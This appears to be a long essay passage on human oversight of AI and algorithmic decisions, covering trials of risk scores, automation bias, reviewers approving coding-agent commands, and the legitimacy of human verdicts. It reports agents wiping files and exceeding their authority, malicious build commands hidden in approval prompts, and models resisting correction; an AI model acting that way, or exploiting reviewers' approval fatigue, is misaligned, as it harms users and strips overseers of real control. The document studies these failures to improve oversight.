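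Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar score in Colorado, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected households, they could see a score for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The algorithm used several hundred facts about the family's history and background, but not the current allegation. The allegation is essential because state law requires an investigation if a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even when the child has no history. A long history does not justify an investigation if the new allegation falls short of abuse or neglect.

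Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury. That drop narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, and that result just meets the standard. Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. The children they chose not to investigate came to less harm than those not investigated by teams without the score. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together old records and let them concentrate on what was new. Almost all the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

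The law ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone, so the trial could not test that directly. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the score did slightly better, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the score helped the teams than that they made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. On the same estimates, relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families without a greater reduction in harm to their children.

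These results are compatible with the bail study. Grimon and Mills compared people with an algorithm to people without one, while Angelova and colleagues compared people with an algorithm to the algorithm alone. Bail judges might also do better with a score than without one, even if most of them do worse than the score alone. The judges also had less to add. They usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a report that included all the algorithm's inputs, and they rarely asked the defendant anything.

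Grimon and Mills suggest limiting an algorithm's inputs so that the people using it know where their own expertise lies. That makes sense where the law requires a human decision. Otherwise, withholding the caller's allegation from a system that could read it would preserve the social workers' advantage by making the system worse.

### When the system has seen more

A person tends to have the advantage when the decisive fact is recent or unusual, or comes out only in conversation. The system has the advantage when the relevant facts are scattered through more material than anyone has time to read, and people who supervise AI agents are increasingly in this situation. Suppose a coding agent has read all 2,000 files in a project and asks permission to delete a folder. The approver sees only the command and the folder's name, so she cannot tell whether the agent has checked that nothing else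 in the project uses the folder. If she refuses because the name looks important, she is reacting to a lack of information, not to a decisive fact that the agent lacks.

She may still know something that isn't recorded anywhere in the project, for instance that a colleague copies figures out of that folder by hand every Friday. The agent would be more likely to learn this by asking whether anyone outside the project uses the folder than by asking her to approve the command. If it only asks for approval, she has to work out what kind of knowledge it lacks, and after enough such requests she may stop trying.

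Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that people can intervene effectively only if they have the power to do so and understand enough to recognise when they should. The approver can intervene but lacks that understanding. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it. They recommend that some people check individual outputs as they appear while others look for patterns over days or weeks. Somebody with a day to read the project could notice that the agent keeps deleting folders people need, which nobody could learn from one command.

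When a decision cannot wait, the system has to show the approver the relevant part of what it has read. The way it does this affects how well the approver judges. In fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of assistance for people checking sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely too much on the AI. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found helped them when it was right without hurting them when it was wrong. With that help, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent.

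A coding agent could similarly show the approver which files mention the folder and when anyone last changed it, without giving its own conclusion. But if the agent has overlooked a program that needs the folder, that program will probably be missing from the evidence too, so she also needs a way to search the project herself. A format that works at first may not keep working. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them hardest towards the AI's answer made them less accurate.

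## Does the human reviewer actually judge, or only approve?

The Google DeepMind researchers knew which sentences were accurate, so they could tell that some raters relied on the AI too much. The charity has no list of correct decisions for its doubtful files. Suppose its system now attaches a proposal, "pay" or "refuse", to each file it refers, and the caseworker confirms or changes it. If she confirms 95 per cent of the proposals in a month, she may have read every file and agreed, or she may have been rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without forming her own judgment.

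If the standard were a written rule, such as a household income below £15,000, the director could check the caseworker's judgment by looking up the incomes in a sample of confirmed files and counting how many were over the limit. She can't do that for "exceptional hardship", so the record looks the same whether the caseworker considered a file or approved it automatically. Asking the caseworker for her reasons doesn't help much, because a good judge may be unable to give any and a careless one can invent them afterwards. The charity has to accept verdicts without reasons to benefit from her tacit knowledge, but this also lets a reviewer who isn't using any go unnoticed.

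The proposal can also change what the reviewer thinks. Her judgment of hardship depends on which facts stand out. If she has just read "refuse" at the top of a file, she may see the brother who could lend money before she sees the eviction notice, and sincerely feel that the applicant doesn't qualify. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting point anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the obstacles to good oversight, along with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An anchored reviewer may already be working hard, so telling her to concentrate won't necessarily help.

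### What reviewers do with a wrong proposal

Teachers sometimes leave a wrong mark in place even when the right one is easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review student work already marked 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were correct. Some reviewed work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh, while others reviewed work with only one, which deserved 2, so the mark was too generous. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI system.

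When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks missed the fair one by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and by 1.6 if they thought an AI had. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. When the mark was too generous, it made no reliable difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

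The size of the remaining errors is at least as striking as the effect of the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. The averages for the harsh mark are what we would see if 46 per cent of teachers had left a colleague's mark unchanged, 53 per cent had left the AI's, and everyone else had corrected it fully. However, no group marked the same work without seeing a proposed mark, so we can't tell how much of the error came from anchoring. Some teachers may have disagreed that each correct answer was worth two points.

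Humanities teachers deferred more to the harsh AI mark than to a colleague's, whereas science and mathematics teachers showed no clear difference. Goulas and colleagues suggest that algorithmic advice may have more influence where the criteria are vaguer. That would be bad news for the charity, but the evidence is thin. The researchers advise caution about the differences between groups, and the humanities teachers had the same kind of checklist as everyone else, so any effect of vagueness would have to come from their usual marking rather than this task. The researchers also leave open whether real ambiguity would make teachers rely more on an AI or judge more independently.

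They attribute the effect of the label mainly to the teachers' beliefs about the AI's competence and responsibility. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself. Teachers answered questions about these beliefs after marking, so they may have been justifying their marks. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

Frequent disagreement with a system isn't a sign of good judgment either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money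 to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did.

Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

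Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI about equally. Without an AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, and with the generic AI, participants' choices turned against women. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Participants often overruled the AIs, but this did not stop the discrimination.

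Participants may have followed the generic AI deliberately, since they knew what it did and had a financial reason to use it. In later interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Participants could intervene but had no criterion for doing so, and they asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI.

Reviewers can bring their politics to the task too. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments with 5,798 people, modelled on welfare decisions in which locals and immigrants were candidates for financial support. This is close to the charity's situation. A caseworker who overrules the system mainly when it proposes paying immigrants is using her own judgment, but the trustees would prefer that she simply approve its proposals.

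### Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands and file operations in one session, so it can ask for approval far more often than a grants system would. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents tended either to interrupt the user often with prompts or to let another language model review actions while giving the user little to see or control. Michael and Roesner warn that people who face too many prompts often grant more permissions than they should.

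*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an agent wiping a drive, and the others demonstrated an attack or identified a weakness. Among the reports of harm and attacks that made clear whether the files were recoverable, 40 per cent involved permanent loss. The paper describes how constant prompts cause approval fatigue, after which users often approve everything blindly or switch on a "YOLO mode" that stops the agent asking. People post about disasters, not uneventful approvals, so the collection can't show how often approval fails.

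Even an alert user could not judge some approval prompts. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks an agent to replace a word in a file, and the approval prompt displays a script that begins by checking whether the file exists. In another, the agent asks to run a routine command that builds a program. A malicious component of the program uses the build to read the key that gives access to the user's other machines. Nothing in the command reveals this, so considering it carefully would protect the user no better than approving it by reflex.

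Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them, and records what each command did to the files. The user can judge the effects instead of guessing them from the command. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The file system gives the user a real opportunity to judge, although a tired user can accept a list of changes as blindly as a command.

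*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Participants considered an action's risk and whether it fit the task, but how closely they checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the work and the time they had. The paper concludes that a permission system shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. It also cites an experiment in which people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those that overstepped its authority. In that experiment, letting users write their own rules blocked fewer of these actions than asking about each one.

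Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that developers accepted proposed code changes faster, and with fewer recorded comments, when an AI had helped write them. This finding is harder to interpret. The developers may have approved the changes without properly checking them, or the changes may have been simpler or good enough to need little comment.

### When almost always saying yes is right

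A reviewer should approve nearly all proposals if nearly all of them are right. Suppose the charity's system makes 1,000 proposals and 950 are right. Each file has only two possible verdicts, so overturning a wrong proposal always produces the right decision. The table compares four imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Proposals approved | Mistakes corrected | Right proposals overturned | Right decisions in the end |
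|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every mistake | 950 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Catches 60% of mistakes, overturns 2% of right proposals | 951 | 30 | 19 | 961 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Overturns 50 at random | 950 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 905 |

Three of the four reviewers approve about 95 per cent of proposals, but one of them makes no mistakes and another makes 95. The reviewer who approves everything does better than the one who overturns proposals at random. A director who saw only the approval rates might think the reviewer who approves everything was the worst of the four. If the director then set a quota of overrides to prove that reviewers were paying attention, the charity's decisions could get worse.

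There is also evidence that some experts agree with AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average. Patient information that the AI lacked did help them. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

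The caseworker could make both mistakes. If she and the system both recommend a grant because the applicant has large debts, their agreement is weaker support than it looks, since both judgments rest on the same fact. If the system is usually right about a type of file and she overrules it on a faint impression, she should have agreed more often. So the charity has a reason to reduce her independence on some files and protect it on others, and it can't tell which are which from how often she clicked "confirm".

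### Telling a judgment from a click

The charity can measure how much a proposal sways the caseworker without knowing the right answer to any file. It takes 200 old files that she won't recognise, labels half of them "pay" and half "refuse" at random, and asks her to review them as usual. Then:

influence of the proposal = share she pays when the label is "pay" − share she pays when it is "refuse"

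If she pays 80 of the first hundred and 45 of the second, the labels' influence is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. A reviewer who confirmed every label would score 100, and one who ignored the labels would score about 0. Because the labels are random, the two groups should contain similar applicants, so her own inconsistency makes the score less certain but doesn't bias it.

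A caseworker can reasonably score above zero, because she believes the labels come from a system with a decent record and so deserve some weight. But the charity refers these files to her because the system is weak on them. If its proposals sway her heavily, the charity gets little of the independent second opinion it is paying for. A low score doesn't show that she is judging the files, since a caseworker who decided by tossing a coin would also score zero.

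The charity can plant errors to check whether she is reading the files. It would choose files on which the trustees all agree, attach the wrong proposal to each and count how many she corrects. On live applications, somebody would also have to stop any error she missed before it reached the applicant. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar trial with 44 physicians, all trained in AI. Those who saw error-free recommendations from a language model scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic accuracy, and those who saw flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. Neither group worked unaided, so the comparison can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

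The charity's difficulty is that everyone agrees only about the easy files. If the system proposes refusing a family whose home has burnt down, any reviewer who reads the file will object. Passing this test shows that the caseworker is paying attention, but she could pass it every month and still follow the system on every hard case.

For doubtful files, the director gets better evidence if the reviewer records her verdict before she sees the system's proposal. Suppose she does this for 200 doubtful files and initially disagrees with the system on 40. After seeing the proposals, she changes her verdict to match the system's on 30 and keeps her own on 10. In the final record, she confirmed 190 of 200 proposals, or 95 per cent. Her first verdicts let the director see that she agreed independently on 160 of those and changed her mind on the other 30.

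Judging first takes more time, and it works only if the reviewer takes her first verdict seriously. If she knows a proposal is coming, she may enter anything and wait for it. She can also still defer to the proposal after judging first. The method shows where she changed her mind, but the charity still has to find out whether she was right to.

For predictions, the charity can compare the caseworker's verdicts with outcomes. If she and the system disagreed about whether an applicant would be evicted, the charity can later check what happened, allowing for the possibility that a grant prevented the eviction. For value judgments, it can give the 30 files to colleagues who have seen neither the proposal nor her two verdicts. If they mostly agree with her first verdict, the proposal probably led her to abandon a sound judgment, although the colleagues could share a bias with her.

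The charity shouldn't leave this comparison to the caseworker's own impression. DHInsights describes experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were sensitive to a treatment and those who weren't. Physicians then treated the patients and saw the results, but failed to notice that the sorting was meaningless, which the results should have revealed. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the treatment had no effect, although patients recovered equally often without it. They did no better than members of the public in an earlier study. The physicians had received feedback one case at a time, and nobody had compared the cases for them.

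### What reviewing does to the reviewer

A caseworker who passes all these tests in her first month may not pass them in her third year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an automated system erodes the abilities that oversight requires. People who use AI for a long time may lose skill and vigilance, they say, and newcomers may never acquire the skill. Their argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. But this is a position paper, and much of the research it cites concerns AI use in general, so it doesn't establish whether a grant reviewer would lose these abilities, or how quickly.

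The risk is greater where nobody can state the criterion. If a charity stops applying an income rule by hand, a new employee can still read the rule. A tacit standard exists only in the people who can apply it, and they learned it by deciding cases alongside someone who already could. A trainee who has only reviewed the system's proposals learns what it usually proposes, and may come to feel that this is what "exceptional" means.

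The system can lose its connection with human judgment in the same way. If the charity retrains its model on the caseworker's confirmed decisions, each proposal she approved without reading counts as her own judgment. Suppose the model wrongly proposes refusing 50 childless applicants and she corrects ten. The new data then contain 40 wrongful refusals attributed to her. The next model will be more confident about refusing such people and may stop referring them to her. Agreement between her and the model would rise even if neither was judging any better. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop, since developers commonly train AI systems on human responses.

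They recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their own skills, and that developers add pauses at the points where a decision matters most. The charity could also give the caseworker one file in ten, chosen at random from the whole pile, with no proposal attached. She would stay in practice, trainees could decide some files beside her, and the charity would have a set of verdicts that the system's proposals had not influenced. These files would take her longer, and when she and the system disagreed on an ordinary one, the charity would normally still follow the system.

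## What gives a human decision without reasons its legitimacy, and who answers for it?

If accuracy is all that matters, the charity should follow whichever of the caseworker and the system judges a file better. But an applicant can accept that a decision was probably correct and still ask what gave the caseworker or the system the right to make it. Legitimacy is the right to decide a matter for others, which is separate from deciding it well. Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for the decision and faces correction or sanction if it goes wrong. A caseworker who can't state her criterion looks weak on both counts, because she can't show the applicant that she applied the right standard and the trustees have no written rule to hold her to.

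### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one person normally has authority over another when the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying than by working things out for himself. For example, a climber who wants to get home alive should obey her guide because he reads snow better than she does. On Raz's view, the guide's instruction replaces her own weighing of the risks. If she added her own hunch to it, she would bring back the errors she hired him to avoid.

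Authority of this kind doesn't depend on stated reasons. Raz thought a directive could settle a question only if people could tell what it required without reopening that question. Two business partners who take a quarrel to an arbitrator need to know who gets the money. If they had to agree with his reasoning first, they would still have to settle the quarrel themselves. The caseworker's bare "pay" can likewise be followed without knowing the reasons for it.

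Raz also allowed that clear mistakes might deprive a decision of its authority even if large ones do not. In his example of adding a long column of figures, a whole-number total is clearly wrong if exactly one of the figures has a fraction, though it may be only slightly off. A total that is out by thousands may look fine until somebody adds up the column again. Similarly, a grant to a man who died last year is a clear mistake, but a bad misjudgment of hardship may be a much larger one that nobody can spot without judging the file afresh.

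Since this authority depends on doing people a service, it belongs to whoever performs the service best. Raz was writing about people and institutions, but his reasoning seems to imply that the charity should follow a model if the model judges ordinary files more accurately. He later made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, which covers the patient who refuses an anaesthetic but not the caseworker.

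The account also justifies her authority to the trustees but not to the people she turns down. The trustees want the money to reach those who need it most, so if she judges need better than they do, they have a reason to follow her. The man she refuses wants to keep his home, and her refusal doesn't help him do that. He may have a reason to accept a fair division of a small fund, but he needs to know that the division was fair to him, and her skill at judging hardship settles only part of that. The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a related objection to Raz. Someone who would do better by following an expert has a good reason to follow her, but that doesn't give the expert any standing to demand it.

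### Office, consent and membership

Other accounts base the right to decide on how a person got it. The caseworker's authority comes from her office. The trustees appointed her under the charity's rules, so she can approve a grant and a shrewder colleague without that appointment can't. The arbitrator's authority comes from the business partners' consent. Applicants to the fund may also sign a form accepting its decisions, but the signature counts for little as consent if the applicant is about to be evicted and has nowhere else to apply.

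Shared membership is a third source of legitimacy. People often accept being outvoted by fellow citizens they think are mistaken, because everyone had an equal say. Scott Hershovitz argued against Raz that the legitimacy of a democratic government depends on its procedures, not only on whether citizens do better by obeying it.

On all these views, the caseworker can keep her right to decide even after someone proves that a model is more accurate. But none of them yet requires the decision-maker to be human. The trustees could give the office to software through the same proper vote they used to give it to her.

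In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson tried to fill this gap with a defence of human judgment that would hold even as machines improved. They expected the argument that people catch machines' errors to weaken over time. They argued instead for what they called role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to the same kind of judgment. A juror might be a defendant next year, so she decides knowing that she could have been the one on trial. They concluded, half-jokingly, that the legal system would be ready for robot jurors when it had robot defendants.

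A juror can satisfy this requirement without stating a criterion, and even without being especially accurate. It is less clear how real the possibility of changing places has to be. The caseworker could lose her job and apply to the fund herself, but a trustee with inherited wealth is very unlikely ever to need it. If a bare possibility is enough, almost any human qualifies, and the theory is little help in choosing which one should decide. If the possibility has to be realistic, the charity should recruit its reviewers from former applicants.

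That might not make their verdicts any kinder. Rachel Ruttan and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had come through a hardship, such as bullying, could be harsher on someone who was failing to cope with it than people who had never faced it. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's case rests on equality between judge and judged, so harsh verdicts from former applicants don't count against it. A bigger difficulty is that their principle doesn't cover every decision. Few patients, for example, mind that software reading their X-rays can't fall ill. The principle seems to fit decisions where one person has power over another, and a hardship grant lies somewhere between a diagnosis and a criminal verdict.

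### Committing to a value

All these accounts treat the verdict as an attempt to get something right, but on Chang's view of hard choices, there is sometimes no right answer to find. If two options are on a par, the reasons for and against them don't favour either. Chang argues that a person can then commit herself to one option, and that the commitment gives her a reason she did not have before. On this view, someone torn between law and graphic design who commits to design becomes a person who should pursue it, without having discovered that it was better.

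In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices, so that a person can intervene when one arises. She rejects the idea that machines should only advise. Algorithms already choose what news people read and decide who qualifies for a mortgage, and she doubts any government could stop machines from making choices for people.

Some philosophers doubt that people can create a reason for an option just by committing to it, because they could then too easily justify whatever they had decided to do. Chang replies that people can do this only when their other reasons don't settle the choice.

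The harder problem for deferral is who is entitled to make the commitment. A person who commits to graphic design is deciding about her own life. When the caseworker gives the last grant to the woman about to lose her flat, she commits the charity's money to the view that keeping a home matters more than reaching a dying father, and the man who goes without the grant had no part in that commitment. Her colleague might commit to the opposite view with equal right. Chang's argument gives the charity a reason to have some person choose, but it doesn't show that the person should be the caseworker. The trustees have a stronger claim to commit the fund because they answer for all of it.

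### Verdicts from a jury

Juries have for centuries decided cases without giving reasons. In most common-law criminal trials, twelve jurors say only "guilty" or "not guilty". English judges lost the power to punish jurors for their verdicts after Bushell's Case in 1670, when a court freed a juror imprisoned for helping acquit the Quakers William Penn and William Mead. American federal courts generally refuse to hear jurors testify about their deliberations. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the Supreme Court made an exception for testimony that a juror had clearly said he was relying on racial stereotypes to convict.

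The safeguards on a jury's verdict are in the procedure around it. The court draws jurors from the community, and lawyers can object to particular ones. Both sides present their evidence in public, the judge explains the law, and many systems require the jurors to be unanimous or nearly so. A convicted defendant can appeal on the grounds that the judge misdirected the jury or wrongly admitted evidence. Unlike the jurors' reasoning, these errors leave a record.

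The European Court of Human Rights considered jury verdicts without reasons in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A jury had convicted Richard Taxquet over the murder of the politician André Cools. Only four of the 32 questions the jury answered concerned him, and those four did not specify what he had done. The Court held that a verdict without reasons does not in itself make a trial unfair, but the accused must be able to understand why the jury convicted him. Precise questions or clear directions from the judge can make that possible. Taxquet had no such help, so the Court ruled in his favour. The following year, in *Judge v. the United Kingdom*, it accepted Scotland's unexplained jury verdicts because the surrounding procedure gave the accused enough information to understand a conviction.

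Jury trial is therefore a better precedent for deferral than it might seem, but a more demanding one. It shows that people can accept an unexplained verdict when they can see who gave it and how. But a jury mostly decides what happened, so a defendant who knows the charge learns from a "guilty" verdict which version of events the jurors believed, whereas an applicant told that his hardship was "not exceptional" may have no idea what the caseworker believed about him.

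### The obscenity cases

The US Supreme Court once took something closer to the caseworker's position. The Court had held that the constitution's protection of speech does not cover obscenity, so somebody had to decide which books and films were obscene. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the Court reversed the conviction of a cinema manager who had shown Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*. Most of the justices agreed on the result, but they could not agree on an opinion explaining it. Potter Stewart wrote that only hard-core pornography fell outside the constitution's protection and that he might never be able to define it. But he said he knew it when he saw it, and that this film did not qualify.

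Stewart may well have been right about himself, but the nine justices did not agree on what was obscene. In *Redrup v. New York* (1967), the Court listed the different tests its members favoured and reversed several convictions, holding that they could not stand under any of these tests. After that, it reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each applying his own test, found the material protected. It usually gave no explanation except a citation to *Redrup*. By 1973 the Court had decided 31 cases this way.

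The method settled each case but gave booksellers no guidance on what they could stock, or trial judges on how to decide the next prosecution. William Brennan, who had written the Court's first modern definition of obscenity in 1957, had given up on defining it by 1973. In an opinion that Stewart joined, he argued that no definition was clear enough to give people fair warning, that the uncertainty frightened them away from lawful speech, and that it left the Court inspecting one item after another. He would have stopped governments from banning such material altogether for willing adults.

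They were in the minority. In *Miller v. California* (1973), five justices replaced the old practice with three questions:

1. Would the average person, applying the standards of the community, find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex?
2. Does the work show, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines?
3. Does the work as a whole lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value?

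Jurors were to draw on their own community's standards for the first two, and nobody had to spell those standards out. Chief Justice Warren Burger saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what Las Vegas would tolerate.

The Court soon had to set limits. A jury in Georgia convicted a man for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the justices watched the film and unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that jurors did not have unbridled discretion over what counted as patently offensive. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held that the third question, about a work's value, depends on what a reasonable person would find in the work rather than on local opinion.

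The law still allows inarticulate judgment, since *Miller* remains in force and jurors apply standards they need not state. Unexplained verdicts failed when they came from a body that other people relied on for guidance. Jurors now answer fixed questions within limits set by statute, and a higher court can correct the extremes. The drawback is that a film can be criminal in one place and lawful in another. The charity could divide its decisions in a similar way. A caseworker deciding one grant is somewhat like a juror, and a verdict without reasons may be acceptable from her. A senior colleague whose decisions are meant to show twenty caseworkers how to judge can't teach them much by writing "reversed" on a file.

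### What a reason commits the judge to

Courts also have a respectable motive for not giving reasons. In *Giving Reasons* (*Stanford Law Review*, 1995), Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. Giving one therefore commits the decision-maker, at least provisionally, to cases she hasn't seen. If the caseworker says that she paid a man because his father was dying, her reason also covers other people with dying fathers. Next month she may meet one who has not spoken to his father for thirty years, or one who could easily borrow the fare. She can still refuse, but she now has to explain why her earlier reason doesn't apply.

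Schauer did not conclude that judges should stop explaining themselves. The commitment that comes with giving a reason is often its purpose, because it lets other people predict decisions and hold the judge to them. Offering a reason also treats the other person as someone to persuade, whereas a parent who says "because I said so" relies on authority alone. But when a decision-maker has good grounds not to commit herself to a rule, because the cases vary too much or she has seen too few of them, giving no reason may be more careful. This argument fits a caseworker in her first month better than one in her tenth year. It also offers little comfort to the applicant, who bears all the harm the caseworker's caution causes.

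Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, rejects the common argument that people should keep the important decisions because they can explain them and machines can't. People want what Cox calls an aligned explanation from a court, one that matches how the judge actually reached the decision. Experiments on whether people report their motives accurately already give some grounds for doubt, but her argument doesn't rely on them. It applies to judges who know their own reasons perfectly well, when those reasons are good.

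Cox's argument depends on normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. Even if a self-driving car had perfect information about whom it would hit by swerving and how badly, its designer might still not know whether it ought to swerve. She distinguishes this from the more familiar problems of getting a machine to do what people want and settling disagreements about what it should do. Even one person with full control over an obedient machine could face this uncertainty.

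Suppose the caseworker is 60 per cent confident that "exceptional" refers to the size of a loss. On that reading, the man who can't afford to reach his dying father falls slightly short, and paying him would waste a little money, which we can score as −2. She gives the other 40 per cent to a reading on which "exceptional" covers losses that nothing can later put right. On that reading, paying him is worth 10. The expected value of paying is:

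0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 10 = 2.8

She pays, although she thinks he probably doesn't qualify. If the charity expects her to explain the grant by defining "exceptional", she can write that his loss is irreparable. That would justify the grant, but it isn't how she decided. She could publish the calculation instead, but institutions usually want an official to state the standard, and an applicant refused on such a calculation might feel that she had gambled with his case. It is also doubtful whether anyone can use a single scale to measure what is at stake under two rival readings of "exceptional".

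Cox then uses the same point against a common argument for machine decisions, that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. This argument assumes that the designers know what "better" means. When they don't, they usually pick an objective and build it in. A system built on the 60 per cent reading would refuse every man in this position, however much was at stake on the other reading. Cox claims that hardwiring an objective in this way can stop a machine from taking uncertainty about that objective into account. She says only that building a machine usually requires such hardwiring, so her objection applies to a common design and not to every possible one. The robot in the off-switch game, for example, keeps several possible objectives open.

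If Cox is right, the ability to explain decisions can't give human judges a better claim than machines. Those who want a human judge will have to argue from something else, such as office or role-reversibility.

### Why Anthropic wants people to be able to overrule its models

AI developers have to decide why their systems should accept correction from people who may not be able to show they are right. *Claude's Constitution*, first published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It tells them not to undermine human oversight, and to put this above their other values, including broader ethical ones, even when they are confident in their reasoning.

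The document says that a model should be cautious about acting alone, but "not because Claude’s reasoning is inherently worse than a human’s". A model often lacks context, can't always check what it hears or consult a colleague, and may be the target of a deception. Its mistakes can also be repeated across many conversations. The main reason for deferring to humans is that nobody can yet verify whether a model's values and abilities are good enough for people to trust its judgment. Anthropic combines this with a comparison of what could be lost in four situations.

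| | Model accepts correction | Model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are good | A little value lost | Perhaps no disaster, but only by luck |
| Its values are bad | People can avert a disaster | Possible catastrophe |

Human judgment does have to be good for something here, because in the lower left-hand box people must notice that the model has gone wrong and stop it. How good it has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a proportion *b* of a system's planned actions are wrong. An overseer stops a wrong action with probability *q* and a right one with probability *r*. If letting a wrong action through costs *H*, and stopping a right one costs *L*, her power to stop the system is worth having when:

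*b* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *b*) × *r* × *L*

If a grants system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and stopping a right decision does as much harm as letting a wrong one through, *q* must be more than 19 times *r* for the overseer to help. The overseer must therefore be very good at telling wrong decisions from right ones. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster 10,000 times worse than a needless halt, *q* needs to be only about a hundredth of *r*. Even someone who stopped such actions at random would help, but only because an action that dangerous should hardly ever go ahead.

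Anthropic's argument relies on the fact that asking a model to do nothing is rarely harmful, so it supports a stop button well. It gives much weaker support to a caseworker's verdict on hardship, where doing nothing may mean a family loses its home.

In the document, legitimacy also comes from something like holding an office. Anthropic receives more trust than the businesses and individuals who use its models because it trains the models and is ultimately responsible for them. Instructions from someone who steals a model, or from a group inside the company that bypasses its official procedures, lack that standing, however wise the instructions may be. Other people have authority over decisions that are theirs to make. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks is mistaken, the model should voice its concern and then fix the bug that way. A business doesn't have to give its reasons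 either. If an airline tells the model not to discuss the weather, the model should assume, as a new employee might, that the airline has a sensible reason.

These grounds mostly don't depend on how well people judge, but Anthropic doesn't treat human judgment as beyond question. It says a fully obedient AI would be dangerous because everything would depend on the good intentions of whoever controlled it. A model may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it may not lie, sabotage or escape to keep people from stopping it.

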